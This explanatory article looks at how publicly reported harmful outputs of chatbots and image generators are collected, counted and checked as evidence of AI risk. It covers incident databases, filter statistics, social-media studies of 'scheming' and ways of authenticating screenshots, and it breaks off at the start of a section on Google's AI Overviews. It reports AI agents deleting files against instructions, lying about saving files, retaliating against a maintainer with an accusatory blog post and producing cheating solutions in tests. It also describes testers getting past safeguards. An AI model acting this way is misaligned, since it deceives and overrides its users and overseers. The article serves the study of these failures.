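# Publicly reported harmful outputs of generative models as evidence in AI risk assessment

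## What is a publicly reported harmful output, and what is it used to show?

Generative models are AI systems that write text or make pictures on request, and some of what they produce is violent, threatening or dangerous. In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard showed the BBC pictures it had got from OpenAI's ChatGPT, including a man with a large head injury and a dead young woman with blood on her face and body. Mindgard had not asked for either subject. Its researchers had slightly altered a widely shared prompt (a user's instruction to a model) meant to produce funny results. The BBC did not publish the prompt in its report, which Graphic Online carried as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI said it had added safeguards, but the researchers said the prompt still produced troubling pictures after further small changes.

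A harmful output is text or an image that threatens, depicts or encourages violence, or that gives dangerous advice. A case is one such output, or a connected series of them, that someone has reported publicly. Journalists, campaigners, lawyers and researchers cite cases as evidence about the risks of AI, but they use them to support different claims. One person may offer the Mindgard pictures as proof that a filter is flawed, another as proof that AI is getting more dangerous. Knowing how a model produces an output helps in judging such claims.

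### How a model produces an output

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. It builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The usual rule gives a token *i* with score *z_i* the probability

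p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T, the "temperature", is a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Suppose that only two openings are in play, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer, and that the refusal scores higher by 2. At a temperature of 1 the harmful opening comes up about 12% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up about 2% of the time, and near zero almost never. The early draws matter most, because every later token depends on them.

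Image generators involve chance too. Many start from random noise and remove it in steps, steering each step toward the prompt. Others build the picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

The same prompt can get a refusal one day and a harmful output the next, with no change to the model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this by running harmful requests with different random seeds (the numbers that start the sequence of random draws). On average, 7.8% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature zero, and 19.4% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the software should always take the top-scoring token, but tiny differences in how hardware rounds numbers can change which token that is when scores are nearly tied. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them, and the paper recommends testing each at least three times.

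A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so getting a polite refusal when repeating a reported prompt does not refute the report. Getting one violent reply in twenty attempts shows that such a reply is possible but not typical.

Companies use several safeguards, the first of which is further training. After the model has learned from its raw data, which includes violent material, developers train it on examples and ratings of good behaviour. This makes refusals and safe alternatives more probable, but it does not reliably remove what the model learned earlier.

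The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company gives the model before the user writes anything. It can set a role, a tone and a list of forbidden subjects. A company can rewrite it in minutes, but the model processes it as more text, and its output may not comply. The company that runs the product may not have built the model. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, and the insurer is the "deployer".

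Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), one filter screens the request before a picture is generated, and a second model checks the input material and then the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these filters with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, an automated grader found that 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules; the filters caught 658 of those and missed 27. The slower "thinking" mode is trained to turn a bad request into a harmless picture, and 464 of its 6,944 pictures broke the rules, of which the filters missed 58. In both modes, a little under 1% of all pictures broke the rules and got past the filters, but the standard mode relied more on the filters because it produced a larger share of bad pictures. OpenAI stresses that the test prompts do not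 resemble ordinary traffic. The figures also depend on the grader, since a violent picture that it judged acceptable would not be counted.

A harmful picture that reaches a user has got past all of these layers, and an outsider can rarely tell from the picture alone which one should have stopped it.

### Incident, issue and hazard

People often call any shocking output an "incident". The organisations that keep records define the word more narrowly, though their definitions differ slightly.

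The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit archive of reported AI harms, with more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; second version, October 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the only cause. Calling it implicated is not a judgment about whether the developer broke the law. The guide defines an issue as a danger, weakness or recurring concern that nobody has yet tied to a qualifying event.

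The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Hate speech counts as a harm to rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so is a hazard.

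The two schemes part company over near misses:

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's reply contributes to a user's injury | Incident | Incident |
| Injury nearly follows, and a bystander prevents it | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| A shocking reply appears, and nobody relies on it or suffers from it | Usually an issue or a product error | Hazard if harm could plausibly follow; otherwise neither |

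The database counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevents the injury, so a violent picture that OpenAI's own filter blocks would not normally qualify.

Many famous screenshots belong in the bottom row. Atherton and McGregor don't count a chatbot's reply as an incident just because it is false or offensive. They also look for something such as a user who relied on the reply, a psychological injury, or a credible chain of events that nearly ended in harm, and they normally leave out failures that stay inside testing. By that standard the Mindgard pictures are probably an issue. That classification is open to some dispute, because Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, said that the images left him "shaken, and in tears", and both organisations count psychological harm. An editor would have to judge whether a professional tester's distress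 is the kind of harm they mean.

The label "incident" mostly records whether somebody got hurt, so it is a poor guide to how much an output reveals about the model. The same threatening sentence might make one reader laugh and take a screenshot, and push another reader, already in crisis, toward self-harm. Only the second case is clearly an incident, but both provide the same evidence about the model.

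### Three routes to a harmful output

How an output came about changes the evidence it provides. Some outputs are unprompted, meaning they appear in ordinary use when the person wanted something else. The best-known example is probably the 2024 reply in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to "please die".

A stranger example came from a £75 plush toy sold in Britain for children as young as three. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how a BBC Wales reporter asked the toy to define the word "sexual". The toy replied "I can't help with killing you" and told her to call the emergency services. She was testing the toy, so this was not quite ordinary use, but she had not been looking for anything about self-harm. Whether the reply counts as a harmful output is debatable, since it reads like a safeguard for suicidal users that was triggered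 at the wrong moment.

Testers elicit other harmful outputs on purpose, to see whether they can, and the effort this takes varies widely. In the tests covered by The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*, a consumer group asked several AI toys how to get dangerous items, including guns, which a curious child might well ask too. A plush rocket called Grok generally refused and referred the user to an adult, while Kumma refused far less consistently. Mindgard, whose business is finding ways around safeguards, had to adjust a prompt before it got its pictures. Both results are elicited outputs, but the toy test is much closer to what an ordinary customer would encounter.

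Some people use generative models because they want to cause harm. Hoffmann describes users of the forum 4chan who, in 2023, made hateful and violent imitations of celebrities' voices with a speech model from the company ElevenLabs. People misuse text and image generators in the same way. The tool may have worked exactly as designed, as Atherton and McGregor point out about fake videos used in scams.

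A tester and an abuser may type the same words and receive the same picture, so the output alone does not show which of them produced it. A harmful output that the user did not try to elicit is evidence of what ordinary users may face. A tester's success is evidence of what the safeguards fail to stop, given a certain amount of effort. Misuse is also evidence that somebody wanted the result and found the tool good enough for the purpose, which a laboratory test cannot establish. These categories overlap in practice, and Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with recklessness and negligence somewhere in the middle.

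### Five claims that a case may have to support

People can easily infer too much from a harmful output, as an early case shows. Microsoft launched an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within days it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline, and its head of research apologised (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Users could tell Tay to repeat their own words, and according to Neowin, a technology news site, some of the shocking tweets were repetitions that people then shared without that context. A repeated sentence is good evidence that Microsoft released a feature without adequate safeguards, but it is no evidence about what the program had learned, so it can't support the usual conclusion that Tay learned hatred from the internet.

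People use reported cases to support five claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before: that a kind of harmful output can happen, that it happens for a particular reason, that it happens at a particular rate, that the problem is getting worse, and that future systems will fail in the same way.

One genuine output is enough to show that a model can produce a given kind of harmful content. This can be valuable if the company has said that its safeguards prevent such outputs, or if nobody had thought of that kind of failure. Often, though, the company has already acknowledged that the failure can happen. OpenAI had published its 27 missed pictures two months before the BBC's report, so anyone who had read the system card had reason to expect that a forbidden image could get past the safeguards. The BBC's report added that this could happen even with a prompt that named no subject.

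A claim about what caused a harmful output needs to rule out other explanations. Nightingale believes that the violent pictures reflect the data on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT. That is plausible, since a model learns what a crime scene looks like from its training data, but it does not explain why this prompt led to crime scenes or why the filters did not block them. Even the basic facts are missing for the plush toy. It appeared to mishear the reporter, which would mean the fault was in speech recognition, but the BBC could not find the manufacturer to ask. To establish the cause in either case, an investigator would want to vary the prompt in a controlled way, see the logs, and ideally get access to the model itself.

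The claim *it happens this often* states a rate, so it needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. This claim does not depend on the one about cause, because one can count failures without knowing what caused them. But it requires records of a great many conversations, most of them uneventful, and usually only the company has those. OpenAI's figure of just under 1% is a real rate, but OpenAI measured it on prompts designed to cause trouble, so it does not show how often an ordinary user sees a violent picture.

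Showing that a problem is getting worse requires measuring its rate at least twice, in the same way. Raw counts are a weak substitute. Hoffmann reports 279 new incidents in the AI Incident Database between the start of 2025 and the autumn of that year, and says that incidents have "surged" as a result of wider use. That may well be true of total harm, but products could still have become safer. If use triples while the failure rate halves, the count still rises by 50%. Hoffmann also warns that the database over-represents attention-grabbing events because it depends on journalism. Counting methods also change. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor, which collects incidents and hazards from news reports, switched in November 2024 from older machine-learning techniques to language models for sorting events, and the OECD is still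 working back through the earlier entries.

The claim about future systems is the hardest to support. It requires a cause and a reason to think that the cause will persist despite new training, filters and uses, and a single case from one model supplies neither. A pattern across many systems is better evidence. Graphic Online reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in 2025 that it could override the safeguards of every system it examined. The weakness is therefore hard to blame on one careless company, and there is some reason to expect it in the next generation too. But the finding concerns skilled people who are trying to break a system, so it is weak evidence about harmful replies that nobody sought. Past incidents also do not support a simple rule that stronger models do more harm. Hoffmann finds only a weak link so far between a model's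 capabilities and the risk of harm, partly because many of the recorded harms involve narrow, single-purpose systems. It is unclear how far that finding applies to models much more capable than those in the database.

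## How does an output become a public case, and which ones never do?

Mindgard's pictures and the plush toy's odd reply became public because a security company and a reporter were looking for harmful outputs. Most people who receive one aren't looking for it and have no news outlet to publish it. Whether their case becomes public depends on a series of steps, and some kinds of output are far more likely than others to fail at one of them.

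*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a funnel with six stages. The table lists each stage with an invented example of how a harmful output might be lost there.

| Stage | What has to happen | How an output might drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can detect it | A user follows calm but wrong medical advice and never learns that it was wrong |
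| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | Readers of a bad leaflet do not know that a chatbot wrote it |
| Recording | A record comes into being and survives | The user closes the window without saving anything |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The conversation was about suicide, and the user keeps it private |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | Only a local paper in a small language covers the story |
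| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The picture shocked people but harmed nobody |

An output must pass through six stages to enter a database, and the losses at each stage multiply. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but suppose that a shocking output has an 80% chance of getting through each stage and a quieter one has a 40% chance. About 26% of the shocking outputs would then reach the database (0.8 to the sixth power), compared with 0.4% of the quieter ones. If both kinds occurred equally often, the database would contain 64 shocking cases for every quiet one.

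Mengesha and colleagues expect the events most likely to become public to be sudden, dramatic, new and plainly the work of an AI system, and to affect an English-speaking person who has the means and the will to complain. Their example is an American chatbot that produces a shocking output, which goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. The Gemini reply of 2024 fits that description closely. Cases of algorithmic bias that somebody takes to court, or that academics find through surveys, are less likely to become public. Among the least likely is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. The harm is real, but no single victim can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the system without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

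Some harmful outputs are easier to recognise than others. Anyone can recognise a death threat, but it takes some knowledge to see that a politely worded answer about drug doses is dangerous. The public record therefore probably overrepresents threats and gore relative to bad advice, which could well do more damage. It also misses many private conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024. Their rough estimate of such conversations in the United States that year is in the millions. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the database's editors would not log a bad reply that had no consequences.

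### How the AI Incident Database decides

Anyone can send a source to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to do with it. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most of these contributors submit articles about incidents that they come across in their reading rather than searching systematically, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to cover foreign stories.

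Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask about each submission:

- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors exclude an article arguing that chatbots are becoming more violent, however good its argument, because it describes a trend rather than a specific event. They also exclude harms that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, such as a leak of staff data from a company's AI project caused by an ordinary lapse in access control.

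Editors normally exclude failures that stay inside testing, errors in private drafts that nobody uses, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. A tester could therefore produce a thousand violent pictures without creating an incident, while a single picture that a pupil sends to a classmate to frighten her could qualify. The rule is a presumption, and editors apply it more loosely than its wording suggests. Among the 12 entries for 2025 that matched the self-harm search, Mengesha and colleagues found three reports of safety tests, six individual cases, and three general stories about many conversations at once. Two of those general stories account for most of the rise in the estimated number of harms, from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, so the rise mostly reflects how two articles were written and is poor evidence of a trend.

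Editors build each record on one main source, and Atherton and McGregor rank the kinds of source they can use. Public documents that directly establish the event come first, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. Next come independent reports with clear sourcing, and then specialised or local outlets with facts that nobody else has. A first-hand post on social media is acceptable when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. Editors should avoid screenshots whose origin nobody can trace. This ranking is sensible, but many harmful outputs first appear as screenshots, so in practice a newspaper often has to report one before editors will add it to the database. Admission therefore depends partly on what journalists find interesting.

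The editors record that somebody has made an allegation in public, without ruling on whether it is true, and try to word the entry accordingly. They use "allegedly" or "reportedly" in the title while a lawsuit is pending, and also after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. If the company admits the event or a court finds that it happened, they can state it directly. If later reporting undermines the core of a story, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged, they should revise the entry or remove it from the incident collection.

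This policy makes the archive possible, since a small team could never investigate every claim. But an entry establishes less than its place in a database might suggest, and the uncertainty can disappear when researchers turn entries into statistics. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from this database and a similar one, AIAAIC. When a report did not say whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the advice had been wrong and the owner had suffered badly. They are open about this assumption, and it does little damage to a study meant mainly to map the kinds of harm that exist, but the figures are not a count of confirmed injuries.

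### Automated collection at the OECD

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses the same sources, mostly news, with hardly any human judgment. A news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The system then classifies each article in a group and adopts the most common label, which may differ from the larger model's. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and checks whether the result belongs with any of the most similar existing entries. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles claim. Its description of the method gives two figures for the number of entries produced each day, around ten in one passage and thirty in another.

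Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards gathered by automated collection, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had. Automated collection also applies the same procedure every day, regardless of whether volunteers are available. But individual entries can represent very different amounts of harm.

One event sometimes becomes several entries. The OECD's monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. Stories about harmful outputs often run much longer. A death may make the news in one month, a lawsuit a few months later and a settlement the year after. Editors at the AI Incident Database would attach all this coverage to one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's data for self-harm cases, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77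 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The monitor can also record many cases as one entry. In March 2026, a British study that documented nearly 700 cases of misbehaving AI systems entered it as a single item, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). A later count of more than 300 cases also became a single item. Li and colleagues left the OECD's data out of their study because nobody reviews the entries by hand and because its definition of an incident is broader. The monitor is still useful for finding cases, but the raw number of entries is close to meaningless as a count without the kind of cleaning that Mengesha's team did.

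### What studies of the databases have found

Researchers who work with the AI Incident Database agree that it is not a representative sample of AI harms, and several have tried to describe how it is skewed. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports. They point out that journalists favour surprising and controversial stories, that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the database, and that almost all the reports are in English. Because journalists favour surprising stories, coverage of a failure could fall once it becomes routine, even if the failure continues.

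Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. They accounted for 68% of the incidents in which one organisation had done both. A company's prominence surely makes an incident more likely to be reported, but these figures alone do not prove bias. The same companies run some of the most widely used AI products, so we would expect them to be involved in many incidents even if news coverage were unbiased. Separating the two effects would require data on how much each company's systems are used.

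The evidence about prolific submitters is clearer. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the top seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the 657 incidents in data from May 2024. The seven include the AIAAIC database and the label "Anonymous", which may cover many people. Four named individuals account for about half of the total, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, who also co-wrote the editorial guide, accounts for 23%.

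So few people do the work that their interests and free time affect what the database contains. Richards and colleagues noticed seven incidents about ShotSpotter, a system that American police use to locate gunfire, and suspected that the focus might come from a small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. They also decided not to use the number of reports per incident as a measure of public interest, because one heavy contributor described stopping the search for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out. An incident with 58 reports may have that many only because a contributor had time to look for them.

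In Agarwal and Nene's list of the outlets that supply the most reports, The Guardian leads with 143, ahead of The Verge and The New York Times. The other leading outlets are also British or American, if Reuters is counted as one of them. In the AIAAIC database, which records countries, the United States accounts for 47% of incidents, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. Chinese companies run chatbots and image generators on a very large scale, so China's low share probably reflects who reads which news sources more than where systems fail.

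Attention also shifts over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the database's reports by subject. Robot accidents were a prominent group from 2015 to 2018 and then faded, while reports about generative AI surged in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. They interpret the decline in robot stories as a change in journalists' interests. The database also shows a dip in 2022, which they attribute to a data collection problem. A reader who didn't know this could take the dip as evidence that AI was safer that year.

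Li and colleagues suspect that the databases contain too many stories the public already understands, such as faked videos of celebrities, and too few about how companies build and test their safeguards, because companies have little reason to publish those failures. In their 499 incidents, they found malicious use 198 times and a failure of safeguards only 13 times. Some of that difference must be real. But when somebody uses an image generator to make a cruel fake, the victim and the police can see the fake but not the safeguard that should have refused the request, so the databases can easily record the event only as misuse.

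### Searching social media directly

Researchers can avoid relying on newspapers by collecting the evidence where users first post it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), a team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried this in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts in which users showed an AI system misbehaving, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work. This is the study that the OECD's monitor condensed into one entry.

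The study looked for "scheming", defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and for related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. A typical case is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer) that deletes files after somebody has told it not to. Violent content was outside the study's aims, and the scoring rules gave almost no credit to posts about deliberate misuse or jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards), so most elicited pictures of gore would not have been counted. The study therefore cannot show how common harmful outputs are, but no other work documents so fully how public posts turn into a count of cases.

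The search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a share link. A share link is a web address on the AI company's site that displays a stored conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, cut the posts to 183,420. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9.

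A post scored 0 if it was irrelevant and 2 if it made a claim without evidence. A 3 or 4 meant there was some evidence, but an innocent explanation remained plausible. A 5 required a transcript or screenshot that made a scheming-related explanation more likely than an innocent one, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. A 9 required unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and hidden misconduct. The team treated scores of 5 and above as credible, which left 895 reports.

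Several people often post about the same event, so the team merged reports with similar wording, then merged reports that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. They also checked 14 viral stories by hand. This left 698 unique incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

No incident scored a 9, and only one scored an 8. In that incident, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

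Shaffer Shane and colleagues name four ways a report could mislead them. The transcript could be fake. The poster could exaggerate or leave out what came before it. The behaviour could be an ordinary error that merely looks like scheming. Or the transcript could come from an experiment rather than real use. Their main defence against all four was to instruct the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertising and unclear context, to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt, and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence suggested otherwise. They looked into the background of some incidents but did not routinely contact the people who had posted them. They compare their collection of reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report their own reactions to medicines. Regulators cannot vouch for each of those reports either, but they find the collection useful.

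To see how well the model scored, two human experts rated 52 posts, and the team measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij

Here O_ij is the number of posts that one rater scored *i* and the other *j*, E_ij is the number expected by chance, and the weight w_ij grows with the square of the gap between the two scores. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Agreement between the two humans was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the humans' consensus score, the best result among nine models.

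This test doesn't show that the model judges better than a person, because the model had to match a consensus, usually the average of two people's scores, which is steadier than either person's alone. The team also picked the winning model on the same 52 posts, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. A bigger concern is that credible reports make up only 0.5% of the posts the model scored. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one worthless post in 500, about 365 of the 895 reports, or 41%, would be false. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule out an error rate like that. The instructions to be conservative may well have kept the rate lower, but 698 is best read as a rough figure.

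### Did misbehaviour really increase fivefold?

News coverage focused on the rise in incidents. The team counted 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents is far too large to be a statistical fluke, and a change of scorer cannot explain it, because the team used a single model for scoring. Growth in general discussion of AI does not account for it either, because the number of incidents per screened post rose almost threefold.

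The monthly count is roughly the product of how often people use AI in ways that give it a chance to misbehave, how often it does so, and how often somebody notices and posts convincing evidence. Only a rise in the second factor would mean that the systems themselves had become worse. If relevant use tripled over those months and misbehaviour became 1.6 times as likely to be noticed and posted with convincing evidence, the count would rise almost fivefold with no change in how the systems behaved.

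A change in how people use AI is a strong candidate explanation for the rise in reports. During the study period, developers released a series of products designed for agents, including OpenClaw, a free framework for running them, and several new coding models. Agents can do things that a text-only chatbot cannot, such as delete a database, so people had more to report as they moved from chatbots to agents. The 1.7-fold benchmark would not capture this shift because it counts posts about all kinds of AI.

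Changes in posting habits are harder to test. The benchmark corrects for a general increase in complaints, but 99.5% of its posts did not count as credible, so it is little help in measuring how readily people post good evidence. Programmers who work with agents can screenshot a full record of commands, which makes a better screenshot than most chats. People may also learn from viral stories what to look for. But the share of screened posts with credible evidence roughly tripled, and newer models may have actually behaved worse in some respects. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate these explanations. The evidence supports a large increase in publicly documented misbehaviour, but not the claim that an average AI system became even three times more likely to misbehave, let alone five. Given the timing, increased use of agents probably explains much of the rise.

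The project, which continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The original study had found 319 between 9 February and 12 March. Unless the method changed, the monthly count must have fallen well below its late-winter level by June, before the reported surge in July.

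Searching X finds incidents without relying on journalists, but Eastern Eye (2026) points out that somebody still has to notice each one, see that it matters and make it public. It also reports that software developers posted most of the more than 1,600 incidents that the Observatory had recorded in 2026. Developers are good at all three steps, but a teenager who gets a frightening reply from a companion chatbot is less likely to recognise it as a fault or post it under their own name. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that many professionals cannot share what they see at work because it is confidential. They also found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. This is partly because of limited news coverage and partly because the database requires certain kinds of harm, which an agent that lies about having saved a file may not cause.

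### How openness affects the count

Companies see far more of their models' behaviour than anyone else does, and they choose most of what they publish. Laws that require them to report incidents are still narrow. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a small collection from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, shows how much companies' choices can affect a count. It lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Like the posts on X, these cases involve agents that overstep or deceive, not violent content. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, and companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent, keeping every incident described in enough detail.

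Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long safety reports that accompany its models, and 13 of the 21 involve a single model, Mythos Preview. The remaining three come from an OpenAI blog post. Google and Meta contributed none, although both took part in the assessment behind the collection, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic probably dominates the list because it writes up individual incidents at length, so the counts are not good evidence that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's or that Google's and Meta's never do.

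The figures cannot rank the companies' models by safety, Anthropic's included, because nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents each one saw and left out. METR was also selective in reporting its own tests. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and listed the ones it thought most interesting.

Critics can draw cases from the failures a company publishes in detail, but if it publishes nothing, they have only what users happen to post. The same applies to harmful pictures, such as the 27 that OpenAI disclosed in its system card. METR warns that there may be much more serious incidents that companies did not report or never caught.

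## How is a reported output checked?

A publicly reported output is only someone's account of what a model produced. Checking it involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the report is authentic, meaning that the system did produce these words or this picture. The second is whether it is fair, meaning that the published part gives an accurate idea of the conversation around it. A doctored screenshot is not authentic, while a death threat that a chatbot did write can still be reported unfairly if the user had asked it ten messages earlier to play the villain in a story.

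### What each kind of proof can miss

The table lists seven kinds of proof in rough order of how well they establish authenticity, weakest first.

| Kind of proof | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Somebody claims to have received this reply | Forgery, cropping, the rest of the conversation |
| Screen recording | The reply appeared on a working page | Changes made before the recording began, earlier attempts, settings |
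| Reproduction by a reporter | The system can produce this kind of reply | Whether the original was real |
| Share link | The company's server holds this conversation | Custom instructions, stored memories, discarded replies |
| Company confirmation | The company accepts that its system produced the reply | The cause, and often the context |
| Server logs | The exact text and time, and often the model version and hidden instructions | Anything the company did not keep, and the user's life outside the chat |
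| Records disclosed in court | Both sides can examine the same record | Sealed passages, and passages that neither side quotes |

Screenshots are easy to forge. Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to rewrite the text on a page before capturing it, and the image file will show no sign of editing. There is also a motive to forge them, since a fake screenshot can embarrass a company as much as a real one. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison mentions having heard that AI providers privately talk about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture. The study of misbehaving agents on X had to rely largely on screenshots.

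A screen recording is somewhat better, especially if the person reloads the page while recording. The browser then fetches the conversation from the company again, and any text rewritten on the page normally disappears, though a browser extension can put it back.

Share links are much harder to fake, because the user cannot rewrite the model's words on the company's site. But a genuine link may still mislead. Many chatbots let users write custom instructions, which the software adds to every conversation. If a user has set an instruction to answer all schoolwork questions with insults and then asks for help with an essay, the link may show only an innocent question and a vicious reply. Some chatbots also store details from earlier conversations and feed them to the model, and the link may not show those details either.

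A shared link may also omit discarded replies, since most chatbots let users generate a new reply to the same message and the link may show only the last one. If each reply has a 2% chance of being harmful, somebody who generates 50 replies has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. The link would be authentic, but a reader would naturally assume that the reply came on the first try.

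A reporter can fill most of these gaps by opening the original conversation in the user's account, with the user present, and checking the settings, stored memories and any alternative replies. News stories about harmful outputs seldom mention whether anyone did this.

A company's admission that its model produced a reported output is credible because the admission is embarrassing and the company can check its logs. A denial may be based on the same logs, but it serves the company's interests, so it deserves less trust unless the company publishes evidence that outsiders can check. Outsiders rarely see the logs without a lawsuit.

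### Why a failed reproduction refutes little

If a reporter types the same prompt and the harmful reply appears again, the original report becomes more believable. A failed attempt to reproduce the reply is much less informative, because replies to the same prompt vary. If the chance of the reply is 1%, a reporter who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The reporter would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and few newsrooms try nearly that many.

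That calculation assumes that the reporter is testing the same system under the same conditions, which is often untrue. The original user may have had a long conversation first, chosen different settings, or used another version of the model. The company may also have changed the product since. TNW (2026) describes searches in which Google's AI presented creatures from online horror fiction as real. When the technology site Digital Trends retried the searches, some answers now labelled the creatures as fictional, and TNW suspects an unannounced fix.

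A chatbot's answers can change without any fix, because many chatbots search the web and find coverage of their own mistakes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false stories, then asked again after publishing articles that debunked them. Grok and one Gemini model then used those articles to answer correctly that some AI-generated images of Earth were not real. Two other Gemini models still got it wrong. A reporter who tested only the Gemini model that answered correctly, after the articles appeared, might have concluded that Gemini had never given the false answer.

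A failed reproduction is weak evidence unless the reporter tests the same model version many times, soon after the event, with the same settings and preceding messages. Even then, the result would mainly show that the reply is rare.

### Real and forged answers from Google's AI Overviews

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. The feature places a generated summary above the ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of terrible answers, some real and some forged. In a blog post on 30 May, *AI Overviews*, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged that the feature had produced some of the answers and denied that it had produced others.

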